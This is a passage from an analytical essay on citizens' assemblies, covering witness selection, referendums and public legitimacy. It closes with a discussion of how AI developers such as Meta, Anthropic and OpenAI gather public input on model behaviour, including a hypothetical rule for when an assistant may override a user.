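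Seven of the 15 came from CESE, the advisory council that hosted the convention. CESE had a stake in the result, because Macron had talked of replacing it with a new chamber and a successful convention would help it survive. The members' final report included detailed recommendations for giving CESE a permanent role in citizen participation. These recommendations had no direct connection with cutting emissions, and it is unclear how they came to be in the report.

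The convention's defenders cite its proposals outside the mandate, including changes to the constitution and a crime of ecocide (severe destruction of the environment), as a sign that members thought for themselves. This is plausible for ecocide, since members had asked to hear from a former environment minister about the idea. The CESE recommendations were also outside the mandate, but they suited the host, so they are weaker evidence of independence.

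CESE sometimes had to compromise with the rest of the committee. Its representatives argued that members should not vote on the legal versions of their proposals, because the lawyers had written them, but the others disagreed. They settled on online meetings at which members could reject a text if at least 15 of them opposed it. Only 68 members took part, and they rejected five of the 95 texts. At the final session, members voted on each original proposal and its legal version as a package.

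Acts of resistance also show only how members dealt with influence they noticed. A member can object to a fine in a draft, but is less likely to notice that a witness was never invited. Giraudet and colleagues conclude that the steering bodies strongly framed the discussion but left members fully responsible for the result. That conclusion seems fair for what the convention proposed, but not for what it left out.

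### How much do witnesses matter?

Who chooses the witnesses matters mainly if hearing them changes members' opinions. Thompson, Escobar and colleagues (2021), in *The Importance of Context and the Effect of Information and Deliberation*, studied three small Scottish juries that considered how to decide on wind farms. One met in an area with a wind farm, one in an area where a wind farm was planned, and one in an area with neither. Jurors answered questionnaires at the start, after the witnesses, after a period of reflection and after the final deliberation. In all three juries, opinions changed most during the witness phase.

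This seems to conflict with the deliberative polls in which people who only received the information barely changed their opinions. But the Scottish jurors also questioned the witnesses and talked informally among themselves during that phase. Thompson and colleagues also found that, although the three juries had a standard design, the size and direction of the changes depended on who was on the jury.

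Researchers in Finland tested whether the order of witnesses matters at an online weekend event about Covid-19 restrictions in March 2021. They split 70 participants into two groups. One questioned a legal expert and a social scientist on the first day and two health experts on the second, while the other group did the reverse. After the first day, support for binding rules rather than recommendations had grown among people who had heard the health experts. They moved back the next day after hearing the other two experts, and by the end the order had made no clear difference. With 35 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

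The Finnish result is reassuring about assemblies that hear experts with differing views, but less so about those where organisers leave a view out. The first-day shift disappeared only after a second pair of experts had spoken, and it might well have lasted if the organisers had invited only health experts.

### South Australia's nuclear waste jury

South Australia's government was seriously considering storing other countries' nuclear waste when it put the plan to a citizens' jury, which rejected it. In May 2016 a royal commission, a formal public inquiry, had recommended that the state pursue facilities for storing used nuclear fuel (World Nuclear News, *Facts alone do not convince South Australians*). A first jury of about 50 people identified the issues the public needed to discuss. A second jury of 328 then met for six days in October and November to consider whether, and under what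 circumstances, the state could take the waste. Two-thirds opposed it "under any circumstances" (The New Daily, *SA citizen’s jury vote against storing nuclear waste*, 2016).

Many critics had predicted that the jury would rubber-stamp the plan. Iain Walker, director of the newDemocracy Foundation, which designed the process, said people who had accused it of "manufacturing consent" now had to "eat their words" (InDaily's *REVEALED* (2016)). The premier, Jay Weatherill, at first suggested the debate was not over, but later called the plan "dead", according to an article on the activist website Linksunten. By then, the opposition leader had also come out against the plan.

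The government's attempts at persuasion may even have backfired. In *Learnings from South Australia’s Nuclear Fuel Cycle Jury*, Carson (2017), who was newDemocracy's research director, reports that the foundation had advised the government to ask the public open questions and not to promote an answer. Much of the material the responsible agency distributed was still one-sided. Jurors showed it to the facilitators as proof that the government had already decided, which made the premier's assurances to the contrary harder to believe.

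But the jury had its own problems with balance. In *Inside the ‘chaos’ and ‘bias’ of the citizens’ jury* (2016), the political scientist Haydon Manning, one of the witnesses, describes how jurors chose the speakers. A group of 12 organisations, five of them opposed to the plan and only a couple in favour, supplied 160 names with short biographies. Late on the second day, the organisers asked jurors for more names, and another 40 went up on a wall without biographies. Each juror got five stickers to put beside the names they wanted, and could put all five beside the same name.

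This system gives a lot of power to anyone who coordinates. If all 328 jurors used their stickers, the 200 names would get about eight each on average. A group of 30 that agreed on five names could give each of them 30 stickers, nearly four times the average, while everyone else's stickers were scattered across the list. Manning heard from others that some jurors seemed to be gaming the vote, but does not prove it.

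The vote selected no economist who could explain the financial model behind the plan, while four critics joined the economics panel. The organisers tried to correct this by adding a member of the modelling team to the panel and inviting the economist Mike Young to address the whole jury. By Manning's count, Young had 12 minutes, while economists who opposed the plan had more than 100 over the day.

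Manning wanted the government to keep investigating the plan, so he was not neutral, but other sources support parts of his account. The official advisory board also noted criticism of how the jury chose its economic witnesses, and concern that some jurors had pressured others while writing the report. Carson describes a faction whose members wore red dots on their name tags to signal "no", and about 30 comments from jurors who felt intimidated. Manning also suspects that opponents of nuclear power were more likely to volunteer. Carson disagrees, and estimates that about 5% of jurors arrived with strong views, much as in the wider community.

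The verdict shows that the government did not control the jury, but others may still have steered it. It is hard to say how much the faction or the lopsided panel changed the result. The jurors' report also raised safety, distrust of the government and the lack of Aboriginal consent, which a better economics panel would not have addressed.

### Which safeguards work?

Hearing from opposing experts is the safeguard with the best evidence, which comes from the Finnish experiment, but it works only if each side gets a fair hearing. In South Australia, Young spoke before a leading critic and had no right of reply. The French convention had plenty of experts but seldom let them test one another's claims. Organisers could easily give each side equal time and a chance to respond.

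Giving members the right to call witnesses has had mixed results. French members could ask for speakers, but the committee often ignored their requests. South Australian jurors had much more control and ended up with a one-sided panel. The sensible arrangement is probably for organisers to guarantee a balanced core of witnesses and let members add to it. In Ireland's assembly on gender equality, seven expert advisers helped the secretariat choose speakers, and 94% of the members surveyed agreed that they had heard a broad range of opinions. That is encouraging, although members can judge this only to a limited extent. Suiter and colleagues suggest that future assemblies could adopt the "bias review group" from an Irish citizens' jury on health, but they offer no evidence of how well it worked.

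Independent guarantors helped in France at least once. When members asked about a referendum with several options, the organisers avoided the question because France had never held one. Cyril Dion, one of the guarantors, insisted that the choice belonged to the members. But Dion was also an environmental activist, and a guarantor with strong views on the subject may be slower to object when the organisers share them.

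South Australia's overseers had too little authority. A five-member advisory board was responsible for making sure the juries were fair. Its members knew about criminal juries and market research but not about deliberative processes, and they first met newDemocracy on the morning of the first jury. Carson complains that there were too many layers of responsibility and that newDemocracy never had the final say. The board pointed out that it had chosen neither the method nor the companies that ran it. Overseers are unlikely to do much good unless somebody decides before the first session what they can veto.

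Published materials let outsiders check whether organisers or experts steered the result. Manning could examine the economics panel in detail because he transcribed a video the organisers had put online. Ireland publishes its assemblies' documents and streams the public sessions. The French convention broadcast some plenary sessions but closed the drafting to the public from the sixth session onwards to protect members from outside pressure. That was reasonable, but it also hid the stage at which experts had the most influence over the wording. Organisers could protect members and still allow scrutiny by keeping drafts private until the vote and publishing every version afterwards.

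Researchers who observe an assembly can record steering but not prevent it if they cannot speak up in time. At least 20 researchers attended each session of the French convention, but they had signed a charter that barred them from releasing early findings or commenting publicly until it was over. The research team at the Irish assembly on gender equality reported to the secretariat after every meeting. When some members complained that others were dominating the discussion, the chair raised the problem and facilitators received new instructions, after which the ratings improved. But the secretariat also paid for this research, and organisers of the earlier abortion assembly had restricted what researchers could ask. An evaluator who depends on the organisers may find it easier to criticise problems in the discussions than the choice of agenda.

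Carson suggests that newDemocracy should have run the South Australian jury as seven local juries of 40 to 50 people instead of one jury of 328. The local juries would have met separately for three or four days, with some variety in their witnesses, and then come together for the last two or three. Carson's main aim is better discussion, but the plan would also provide a different kind of check, because it would come close to running the same assembly several times. If the juries reached similar conclusions after hearing different experts, critics could hardly blame the choice of witnesses. If they disagreed, everyone would know before the final vote.

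## Do voters accept an assembly's answer?

An assembly's endorsement can win votes, mainly from people who know that the assembly exists and believe that its members are ordinary citizens. Many voters don't know that it exists or that ordinary citizens sit on it. Two Canadian assemblies proposed new voting systems almost unanimously, but both proposals failed in referendums.

### Two assemblies on how to vote

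British Columbia and Ontario both used first past the post, in which the candidate with the most votes in each district wins its only seat. Under this system, a party's share of seats can differ widely from its share of votes. In British Columbia in 1996, the centre-left New Democratic Party (NDP) stayed in power with 3% fewer votes than its rivals, and in 2001 the Liberals won 77 of 79 seats with 57% of the vote. The new Liberal government then set up an assembly of 160 citizens, which met in 2004.

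The members designed two alternatives. Under the single transferable vote (STV), each district elects several representatives and voters rank the candidates. Candidates who reach a set number of votes win, and ballots for eliminated candidates pass to the voter's next choice. Under the mixed member proportional system (MMP), voters choose a local candidate and a party, and extra seats bring each party's total close to its share of the vote. Members preferred STV by 123 to 31, according to the Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform's *Easy as 1, 2, 3* (2004). They then voted 142 to 11 against keeping the existing system and 146 to 7 to propose STV to the public, according to the assembly's website.

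Ontario copied much of this model in 2006 and 2007, with an assembly of 103 members. The members preferred mixed-member proportional representation (MMP) to the single transferable vote (STV) by 75 to 25, and to the existing system by 86 to 16 (Stephenson and Tanguay 2009, *Ontario’s Referendum on Proportional Representation*). They then voted 94 to 8 to put the proposal to the public (Santucci 2007, *Ontario will vote on MMP*).

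In each referendum, the new system needed 60% of the vote across the province and a majority in 60% of the electoral districts.

| | British Columbia, 2005 | Ontario, 2007 | British Columbia, 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed system | STV | MMP | STV |
| Members for and against proposing it | 146–7 | 94–8 | No new assembly |
| Voters in favour | 57.7% | 36.9% | 39.1% |
| Districts with a majority in favour | 77 of 79 | 5 of 107 | 7 of 85 |
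| Districts needed | 48 | 64 | 51 |

### A majority that lost

British Columbia's 2005 proposal easily met the district threshold but fell 2.3 points short of the required 60% of the vote, according to Elections BC's *Report of the Chief Electoral Officer* (2006). It would have passed if roughly 40,000 people had voted Yes instead of No. In the election held the same day, the Liberals kept their majority in the legislature with a smaller share of the vote than the proposal received, winning 46 of the 79 seats with 45.8%.

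In *The 2005 and 2009 Referenda on Voting System Change in British Columbia*, Pilon (2010) finds no compelling legal or historical precedent for the 60% rule, although a government can reasonably ask for broad support before it changes electoral rules. Many observers saw the rule as the premier's concession to opponents of reform in his cabinet. Pilon also points out that the government spent $5.5 million on the assembly and only $800,000 on publicity for the referendum. Other Canadian researchers doubt that the government designed these rules to defeat the proposal.

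In a poll a few weeks later, 47% of respondents thought the proposal had failed, 39% wanted the government to introduce STV anyway, and 14% were unsure. The government decided to hold a second referendum on the same proposal.

### Why support fell by 2009

In *Who Killed BC-STV?* (2009), Carty, Cutler and Fournier compared surveys of voters from the two referendums. In 2005, people who knew about the assembly were far more likely to vote Yes, especially if they knew its members were ordinary people and not a government-appointed elite. By 2009, this effect had almost disappeared.

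The 2005 finding is only a correlation, and people who already wanted reform may have paid more attention to an assembly that proposed it. But if that fully explained the correlation, it should have persisted in 2009, when reformers still had the same reason to know about the assembly. Its disappearance suggests that the endorsement persuaded some voters in 2005, while the assembly was recent news. Carty was not a detached observer, since he had been the assembly's research director, but the 2009 finding does not make the assembly look good.

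Most of the lost support came from two groups. About half of Liberal voters backed STV in 2005, but only one in five did in 2009. Support among people who chose a party during the campaign fell from 63% to 43%. Support among NDP and Green voters dropped by less than five points and stayed above 60%. Liberal voters had become more comfortable with a party winning most of the seats without most of the votes, and by then the existing system had given their own party two majorities in a row.

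In surveys, voters answered an average of 2.5 out of six factual questions correctly in 2009, barely better than in 2005, and more than a third admitted that they knew nothing about STV. Knowing more made no difference to Liberals' support for STV, and other voters liked it more the more they knew. These findings do not support opponents' claim that people rejected STV because they had learned more about it.

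The ballot question had also changed. In 2005 voters answered a question, written by the assembly's members, on whether the province should adopt the system the assembly had "recommended". In 2009 they chose between the existing system and one "proposed" by the assembly. Carty and colleagues suppose that the new wording explains some of the fall in support, because it made the threat to the status quo clearer, but they did not test this. Pilon puts more weight on the parties, arguing that after two lopsided elections, supporters of both main parties were unsure of their prospects in 2005 and saw STV as a kind of insurance. The more normal result of the 2005 election removed that worry.

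Two Canadian referendums were on proposals that did not come from an assembly. In Prince Edward Island, 36% of voters supported a system based on a commissioner's report in 2005. In British Columbia's third vote, in 2018, 38.7% favoured proportional representation, according to the Legislative Assembly of British Columbia. Assembly proposals won similar shares in Ontario (36.9%) and in British Columbia in 2009 (39.1%), so the assemblies' endorsement made no visible difference in either vote. Only British Columbia's 2005 proposal did noticeably better. The rules and campaigns differed, so four or five referendums cannot settle the matter, but they suggest that an assembly's endorsement adds little support once people have forgotten what the assembly was.

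### Ontario's members and Ontario's voters

In Ontario the gap between members and voters was very large, and much of it probably reflects how much each group knew. Rose (2007), in *The Ontario Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform*, reports that 9% of members could answer at least three of four questions about voting systems before their training, and 81% could afterwards. Rose was the assembly's academic director and taught the course. Halfway through the referendum campaign, a poll found that 47% of the public knew nothing about the choice and another 41% knew very little. British Columbia had posted its assembly's report to every household, but people in Ontario had to ask for a copy.

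Better publicity would probably not have been enough for MMP to pass. Stephenson and Tanguay surveyed 1,000 people just after the vote and found that those who felt familiar with MMP were more likely to support it. But many did not share the concerns MMP was meant to address. Only 43% thought it unacceptable for a party to win most of the seats without most of the votes, and 44% preferred majority governments, while 31% preferred the minority governments that MMP would make more common. Stephenson and Tanguay conclude that even a more informative campaign would not have raised support to 60%.

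The members differed somewhat from these voters even before the assembly began. Rose thinks it plausible that people with no interest in changing the system ignored the invitation. So we can't assume that the whole province would have voted as the assembly did if everyone had taken the assembly's course.

### Oregon's one-page statements

The US state of Oregon has tried to give voters a panel's reasons as well as its conclusion. Under its Citizens' Initiative Review, which began in 2010, about two dozen voters spend several days studying a measure already on the ballot. They question supporters, opponents and experts, then write a short statement of the main facts and the best arguments on each side. The state prints this statement in the official pamphlet it sends to voters before the election.

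Gastil, Knobloch and colleagues (2018) studied the review's first year in *Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review*. In an online experiment, they randomly assigned voters to read the panel's statement on a measure to lengthen prison sentences for certain repeat offenders, different official material, or nothing extra. Those who read the statement knew more about the measure and were less likely to support it. Because assignment was random, the statement must have caused most of the difference. The researchers also ran a telephone survey, which found similar differences between voters who had used the statement and those who hadn't. That evidence is weaker because people who read official pamphlets differ from those who don't.

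In the election, however, voters went against both panels. The first had opposed the sentencing measure by 21 to 3, but it passed with about 57% of the vote. The second had supported a measure on medical marijuana dispensaries by 13 to 11, but voters rejected it. The experiment tested the effect of reading a statement, whereas in an election many people never open the pamphlet or have already made up their minds.

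Oregon's statement includes arguments that voters can check and use even if they disagree with the panel, whereas British Columbia's ballot named only the source of the proposal. The difference is important on moral questions, where voters may want to know the members' reasons before giving their answer any weight.

### French members who did not want a referendum

The French climate convention could have put its proposals to a referendum, but its members mostly chose not to. Giraudet and colleagues heard three main arguments against holding one: the public would not be as "enlightened" as the members had become, people would ignore the proposals and vote to punish or reward President Macron, and the members would have to defend their work in a national campaign, which was far more than they had agreed to when they joined.

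The argument about Macron has some force, since party loyalty seems to have influenced many Liberal voters in British Columbia. Some members replied that a ballot listing each proposal separately would make a protest vote less likely, because people could approve some and reject others. The anxiety about campaigning is also understandable, but organisers could avoid it by telling members at the outset that they would not be expected to campaign.

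The public probably did know less than the members, but that is an awkward reason to refuse a vote. Members had learned a great deal because the state paid for nine months of hearings. If knowing less disqualifies the public from judging the result, no assembly that informs its members well would have to put its proposals to voters. The members did support referendums on two constitutional changes and on the crime of ecocide. Giraudet and colleagues note the irony that the constitutional referendums, which needed parliamentary agreement, were harder to hold than the ones members turned down.

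The convention was somewhat detached from the public throughout. Of the 116 members who answered a question about their role at the first session, only 19% said they would speak for the broader public, while 36% said for themselves. Anyone in France could send ideas through the convention's website, and about 3,400 contributions arrived, but members hardly used them because they already had too much to read. Members did worry about appearing credible, and opponents of the shorter working week and the lower speed limit warned that such proposals would damage the convention's reputation.

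### Support for the proposals, doubts about the people

The research team also surveyed two representative samples of about 1,000 people each, one in April and May 2020, before the convention published its proposals, and the other that autumn. Each measure proposed for a referendum had the approval of more than 65% of respondents, and support was similar in both surveys.

The same surveys found little confidence in the convention. In the autumn only 42% of respondents had heard of it, and 74% of those, or about 31% of the whole sample, doubted that its members were representative. Respondents also expected the government to adopt only the measures it liked and saw the convention as a publicity exercise.

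These findings are compatible, because a person can like a proposal without knowing or caring who wrote it. The 65% therefore measures the popularity of the ideas and is almost no evidence of whether the convention made them more acceptable. It is also a poor forecast of a referendum. In April 2009, about a month before British Columbia's second vote, the campaign for STV published a poll showing 65% in favour, yet STV won only 39%. Most respondents in that poll did not know there was a referendum. French voters would likewise have heard much more from opponents during a campaign, including about what the measures would cost them.

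Opinions about assemblies in general were just as mixed. Only 28% of the autumn sample trusted randomly chosen citizens to deliberate productively on complex issues, yet 63% wanted a permanent assembly of 150 such citizens with the power to veto laws passed by parliament. Perhaps many respondents trusted politicians even less, or liked the idea of a check on parliament. Support for assemblies in a survey does not mean people would accept a particular decision they disliked.

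### Do assemblies make defeat easier to accept?

Researchers have used experiments with hypothetical decisions to test whether people's approval depends on the process or the outcome. In *Catching the 'Deliberative Wave'?*, Goldberg and Bächtiger (2023) had about 2,000 Germans judge fictional citizens' forums that varied in size, powers, margin of the vote and other features. Respondents were wary of forums with binding powers and preferred large advisory ones that reached clear majorities. They also considered a forum more legitimate when they liked its recommendation.

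That preference for a favourable outcome limits how far an assembly can reconcile the losing side to a decision. Someone who strongly opposes abortion is unlikely to change their mind about a liberal law because 99 strangers endorsed it, though a fair process may still make them a little less resentful. But the people in these experiments read only a few lines about an imaginary forum. That can't reproduce a real dispute, in which campaigners on the losing side also tell their supporters that the organisers rigged the process, as some did in Ireland.

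Holding an assembly and then ignoring it can hurt political support more than never holding one. In *Can the use of minipublics backfire?*, Van Dijk and Lefevere (2023) tested this on 3,102 people in Belgium. Compared with an ordinary decision by politicians, an assembly tended to raise political support when the government fully adopted its recommendations and to lower it when the government did not. The experiment measured immediate reactions to a written scenario, so it cannot show how long the loss of support would last. Still, it gives governments a practical reason to commission an assembly only if they are willing to act on the result.

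Giraudet and colleagues cite studies from the United States, Canada and Ireland as growing evidence that mini-publics can build public support, but they consider France an exception. Together, the French surveys and the Belgian experiment suggest one possible reason. Many people who had heard of the French convention expected ministers to pick out the proposals they liked, and an assembly that looks like a publicity exercise can do little to build public support.

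### Lafont's objection

Experiments can show whether people do defer to assemblies. Lafont's objection is about whether they should. It can be set out in four steps.

1. Members change their views through a discussion that the rest of the public has not had, so their conclusions may differ from what most people think.
2. A citizen who disagrees with the assembly does not know whether its reasons would have persuaded her. She might have ended up in its majority or in its minority.
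3. She cannot hold the members to account either.
4. To defer to them, she would therefore have to trust them blindly, and people who obey laws on blind trust are not governing themselves.

Lafont's argument applies most strongly to an assembly whose members are well informed and unbiased, because they may move furthest from the opinions of everyone outside it. The French members' first argument against a referendum comes close to proving her point, because they treated the difference between their knowledge and the public's as a reason to leave the public out.

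One reply is that voters can have good reasons to trust an assembly. Nobody can study every issue, so people constantly rely on others when they have such reasons. If a citizen knows that the members were people like her, had nothing to gain and heard both sides, their conclusion is useful evidence of what she would think with more time. On this view, the voters in British Columbia who knew little about STV but trusted the assembly were behaving sensibly.

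The case for trusting an assembly is strongest when its members are nearly unanimous. If 146 of 153 members support a proposal, and they began with the same range of opinions as the public, a randomly chosen citizen would probably have joined them. The French vote on assisted dying was less conclusive, because almost a quarter of members remained opposed. Someone who already opposes a proposal also differs from a randomly chosen citizen, and she needs to know what happened to the members who started out agreeing with her. If most of them changed their minds, she has a good reason to reconsider, but she has much less reason if they all kept their view and the undecided members moved. Organisers seldom publish this information, and Ireland's abortion assembly had too few opponents to provide it. Self-selection and biased choices of witnesses would further weaken the case for trust.

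Another reply is that most assemblies only advise, so nobody has to defer to their members. This largely answers the objection when a parliament debates and changes the recommendations, as France's did with assisted dying, but it fails when politicians present the advice as the voice of the people to avoid arguing for it themselves. Lafont, who does not oppose every use of assemblies, would rather have them challenge majority opinion and inform public debate than make decisions in the public's place.

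The remaining reply is to hold a referendum, which removes the need for deference because citizens can reject the assembly's answer, as they did in Ontario. Irish voters ended the constitutional ban on abortion by referendum. But a referendum does not by itself close the gap in knowledge that Lafont describes. People can still vote Yes only because they trust the assembly's recommendation, or No because the proposal is unfamiliar, without considering the members' reasons. Oregon's statements address this more directly by giving voters some of the panel's reasons before they decide. They can help only the people who read them, so a government that wants an informed verdict would have to spend much more on the referendum campaign than British Columbia did.

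## What does this record imply for value questions about AI?

A citizens' assembly could probably help write general rules for how AI systems should behave, but it would be a poor way to rule on an urgent case. AI developers have mostly used deliberative polls and online surveys instead, which are quicker and cheaper and leave developers free to decide what the answers mean.

### Deliberative polls at Meta

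Meta has held three deliberative polls on chatbots and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user). Meta works with the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab and polling firms to recruit a representative sample in each country. Participants talk online in groups of eight to ten, with an AI moderator.

| Date | Participants | What they favoured |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 1,545 in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US | Chatbots that use past conversations, as long as users know |
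| October 2024 | 887 in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey | Agents that remember users and respond to emotional cues, with user controls |
| November 2025 | 503 in India and the US | Agents for low-risk tasks, and for riskier ones if safeguards such as the user's final approval exist |

The polls have safeguards that few citizens' assemblies can match. In 2024, a control group of 1,033 people answered the surveys before and after the event without deliberating, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025). In 2025, Meta shared the project with Cohere, Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash, and academics and non-profit groups checked the briefing materials for balance, according to the lab's *People Shaping AI*.

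The choice of question is a weaker point. One of the two questions in 2024, quoted in the lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, was how AI agents should "provide proactive, personalized experiences for users", which presupposes that they should. Participants could express reservations, and they asked for user controls. But a steering body with no products to sell might have first asked whether people wanted such agents.

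Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* credits the 2023 poll with shaping user notifications, the company's approach to chatbot memory and a more neutral default style for its agents. It is hard to tell how much of this Meta would have done anyway, since a company that builds personal assistants has its own reasons to let them remember conversations. The most specific example is "mute assist", a tool with automatic speech detection that Meta gave creators after a 2022 poll on bullying in virtual reality. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, updated four months after its poll, lists what participants wanted but no resulting product changes.

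### Surveys at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, trains them partly on a written set of principles that it calls a constitution. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate such a document more easily than the scattered judgments of hired raters. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, trained a model on principles they had gathered online from about 1,000 Americans. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore reports that this model's answers were less biased in some areas than those of the model trained on the company's own principles.

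The experiment shows that a developer can train a working model on principles from the public. But those principles may not have been well considered, because participants did not meet to hear witnesses or argue with one another. Anthropic also did not make the process its normal practice. A small internal team wrote the new constitution that the company published in January 2026, with input from Claude and a handful of outside experts.

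OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began in 2023 by giving grants to ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to build prototypes for gathering public input. Landemore, who advised the programme, complains that it fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could support.

OpenAI then ran its own survey, described in *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries each read 5 to 20 requests to a chatbot, chosen because people might reasonably disagree about the right answer. They ranked four possible responses to each request and explained their choices. An AI model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. Participants agreed with the AI ranking about 80% of the time.

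If that figure counts pairs of responses, random rankings would agree half the time, so it is less impressive than it sounds. The average also matters less than where people disagreed with the Model Spec, which was mainly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Agreement was high on honesty and fairness, which few people oppose.

Researchers and an AI model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the proposals matched what they had meant. The reviewers had a fair reason not to accept everything, because they had to consider dangers that a person ranking four responses would not see, such as whether a permissive rule would allow large-scale political manipulation. But an assembly could have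 heard evidence about that danger and weighed it, whereas OpenAI's participants judged each response in isolation. OpenAI says that more consequential changes would need more deliberation.

### Assemblies that developers did not commission

Public bodies, universities and campaigners have organised panels on AI that are closer to citizens' assemblies, including a Belgian citizens' panel in 2024 and a People's Panel on AI in Britain. Fifty-nine residents of the Liverpool City Region debated data and AI in March 2025 (Civic Data Cooperative, *Liverpool City Region Residents' Assembly on Data and AI Innovation* (2025)). They produced a charter of 11 principles, which the regional mayor's "AI for Good" initiative backed (University of Liverpool, *Liverpool City Region Community Data and AI Charter*). That November, 40 people in French-speaking Switzerland agreed on 20 proposals (EPFL AI Center,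 *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026)). In April 2026 the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia convened its first statewide assembly, on how AI and other technology could help people who are old or need care (*Citizens' assembly on public services with AI*).

None of these organisers runs a widely used chatbot, so their panels can influence public services and regulation but cannot change how an assistant treats its users.

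The House of the People, a British assembly set up by grassroots campaigners, chose AI for its second sitting, scheduled for 19 to 22 February 2026. It is independent of AI developers and the government, but its recruitment is a problem because people who hear of a campaign's assembly and apply are likely to share some of the campaign's politics. Anyone in the UK could enter the lottery (House of the People entry form), and the organisers then weighted the draw by age, region, income and other traits. At the first sitting, in July 2025, more than 85% of the 85 members agreed on priorities that included taxing wealth and cutting ties with Israel (House of the People, *The People's Charter*). Measuring the skew would require a poll on the same proposals.

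In June 2026 an Irish parliamentary committee recommended a citizens' assembly on how the country should deal with the changes AI will bring, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). James Geoghegan, the committee's vice chair, mentioned education, health care, public services and jobs. A remit that broad would resemble the gender equality assembly's long task list, and would leave the same room to adopt some recommendations and not others. In Britain, a report described in the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* calls for a permanent assembly on AI and society.

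### Does the case for assemblies carry over?

The argument for using assemblies on AI is simple:

1. Citizens' assemblies handle moral disputes competently.
2. Some questions about how AI systems should behave are moral disputes.
3. Therefore, citizens' assemblies can help settle some questions about how AI systems should behave.

The second premise is hard to deny. Two people can agree on what a chatbot might say to an adult considering assisted death, and on the likely effects, but still disagree about what it should say. But most AI questions also have a factual side, and assembly members would need reliable evidence on it before they could apply their values to reach an answer.

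The first premise is true within limits. Members in Ireland and France learned a lot and produced conclusions that parliaments could use. But the Irish assembly had few opponents of change, deliberation seldom altered anyone's basic values, and voters and legislators made the final decisions. Those assemblies also dealt with old disputes. Irish campaigners had argued about abortion for decades, and the French members could question specialists from places where assisted dying was already legal. An assembly on a new kind of AI agent might have no such experience to draw on. Its members could still reason well, but they would rely more on forecasts and the people who made them.

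Even if both premises hold, a developer differs from a government in ways that could stop an assembly from helping. For one, it has many more value questions to answer. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* refers to hundreds of questions that arise once AI systems act for people, and notes that companies are deciding them in practice by releasing the systems. The Irish assembly spent nine and a half days on abortion alone. If an assembly needed only four days per question, 100 questions would take 400 days of meetings. Members could therefore settle only a few general rules, which somebody else would have to apply.

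Speed is less of an obstacle than it appears, although an assembly that assessed one AI model would often report on an outdated product. With about four months of preparation, assemblies like those on abortion and assisted dying take eight or nine months before the commissioning body replies. AI models change faster. OpenAI used GPT-5 in its August 2025 survey, and researchers who published in November 2026 were experimenting with GPT-5.6 Sol.

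The documents that guide the models can last longer, though. Anthropic published its new constitution more than two years after its experiment with public input, enough time for two or three assemblies. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a document whose parts the company can revise separately, so an assembly could work on one part without delaying the rest.

A chatbot's users are also spread across the world. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to Landemore. An Irish assembly advises on laws that will bind the Irish, but a user in Nigeria has little reason to accept a rule because 100 Irish people approved it. A single global panel would have too few members from each country. If it had 100 seats allotted by population, the UK would get one. Meta's 2024 poll more practically drew a separate sample in each country. If separate panels reach the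 same answer, a developer has good grounds for a common rule, and if they disagree, the developer at least knows where a common rule would cause trouble.

The most serious difference is that an AI developer can choose the question, supply the evidence, interpret the answer, train the model and report on whether the model complies. Governments do several of these things too, but opposition parties, courts and voters can object, and anyone can compare a recommendation with the resulting statute. A developer's customers can leave and regulators can intervene, but neither can easily see whether a model follows a particular recommendation.

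### A general rule on overriding the user

Suppose a developer asks an assembly when an AI assistant should act against a user's wishes to prevent harm. Members might consider a man who tells his assistant that he has stopped taking his epilepsy medicine but still drives to work, and that it must not tell anyone. The assistant can read his calendar and send messages. It could keep his secret, urge him to see his doctor, refuse to help him plan his journeys, or contact the doctor without his permission. Members would have to decide how serious and likely a harm must be to justify each step, and whether danger to other people counts for more than danger to the user.

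AI enthusiasts and people who fear the technology would probably volunteer for an assembly on AI more readily than everyone else. Organisers could correct for this by setting quotas for how much people use AI and how far they trust it, as Climate Assembly UK did for concern about climate change. They should also include people who never use an assistant, because the advice an assistant gives one driver can endanger others on the road, including those who don't use one.

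Members would probably reason well about this question, because it is a conflict between freedom and protection, which most people have met in their own families. But the right answer depends partly on how often the assistant is wrong. Suppose that 100 out of a million conversations involve a real danger. The assistant spots 90 of them, but it also raises a false alarm in 1% of the other 999,900, or 9,999 conversations. Fewer than one alert in 100 would then be genuine, and a member who liked the idea of alerts might well change their mind. If a later model cut the false alarm rate to 0.01%, there would be only about 100 false alarms, and nearly half of the alerts (90 of about 190) would be genuine.

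Members could allow for this by writing a condition into the rule, for example that an assistant may contact a doctor without permission only if tests show that at least half of such alerts are genuine. Such a rule would remain useful after the developer replaced the model that members heard about.

The developer would normally supply the error rates, but it would have a stake in the result. It might fear bad publicity after a preventable death, or losing customers who don't want an assistant that informs on them. Members should get the figures from independent testers. They should also vote separately on each step the assistant could take.

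It would be unusually difficult to check whether developers had followed an assembly's recommendations. A developer could copy the assembly's rule into its guidelines and still sell an assistant that ignored it. OpenAI found that its Model Spec left enough open for different AI models to interpret it differently. Outsiders would have to run test conversations and publish how often the assistant followed the rule. Developers would also be likely to adopt recommendations selectively. A company risks little by having its assistant advise people to see a doctor, but it could lose a customer if the assistant sent a message without that customer's knowledge.

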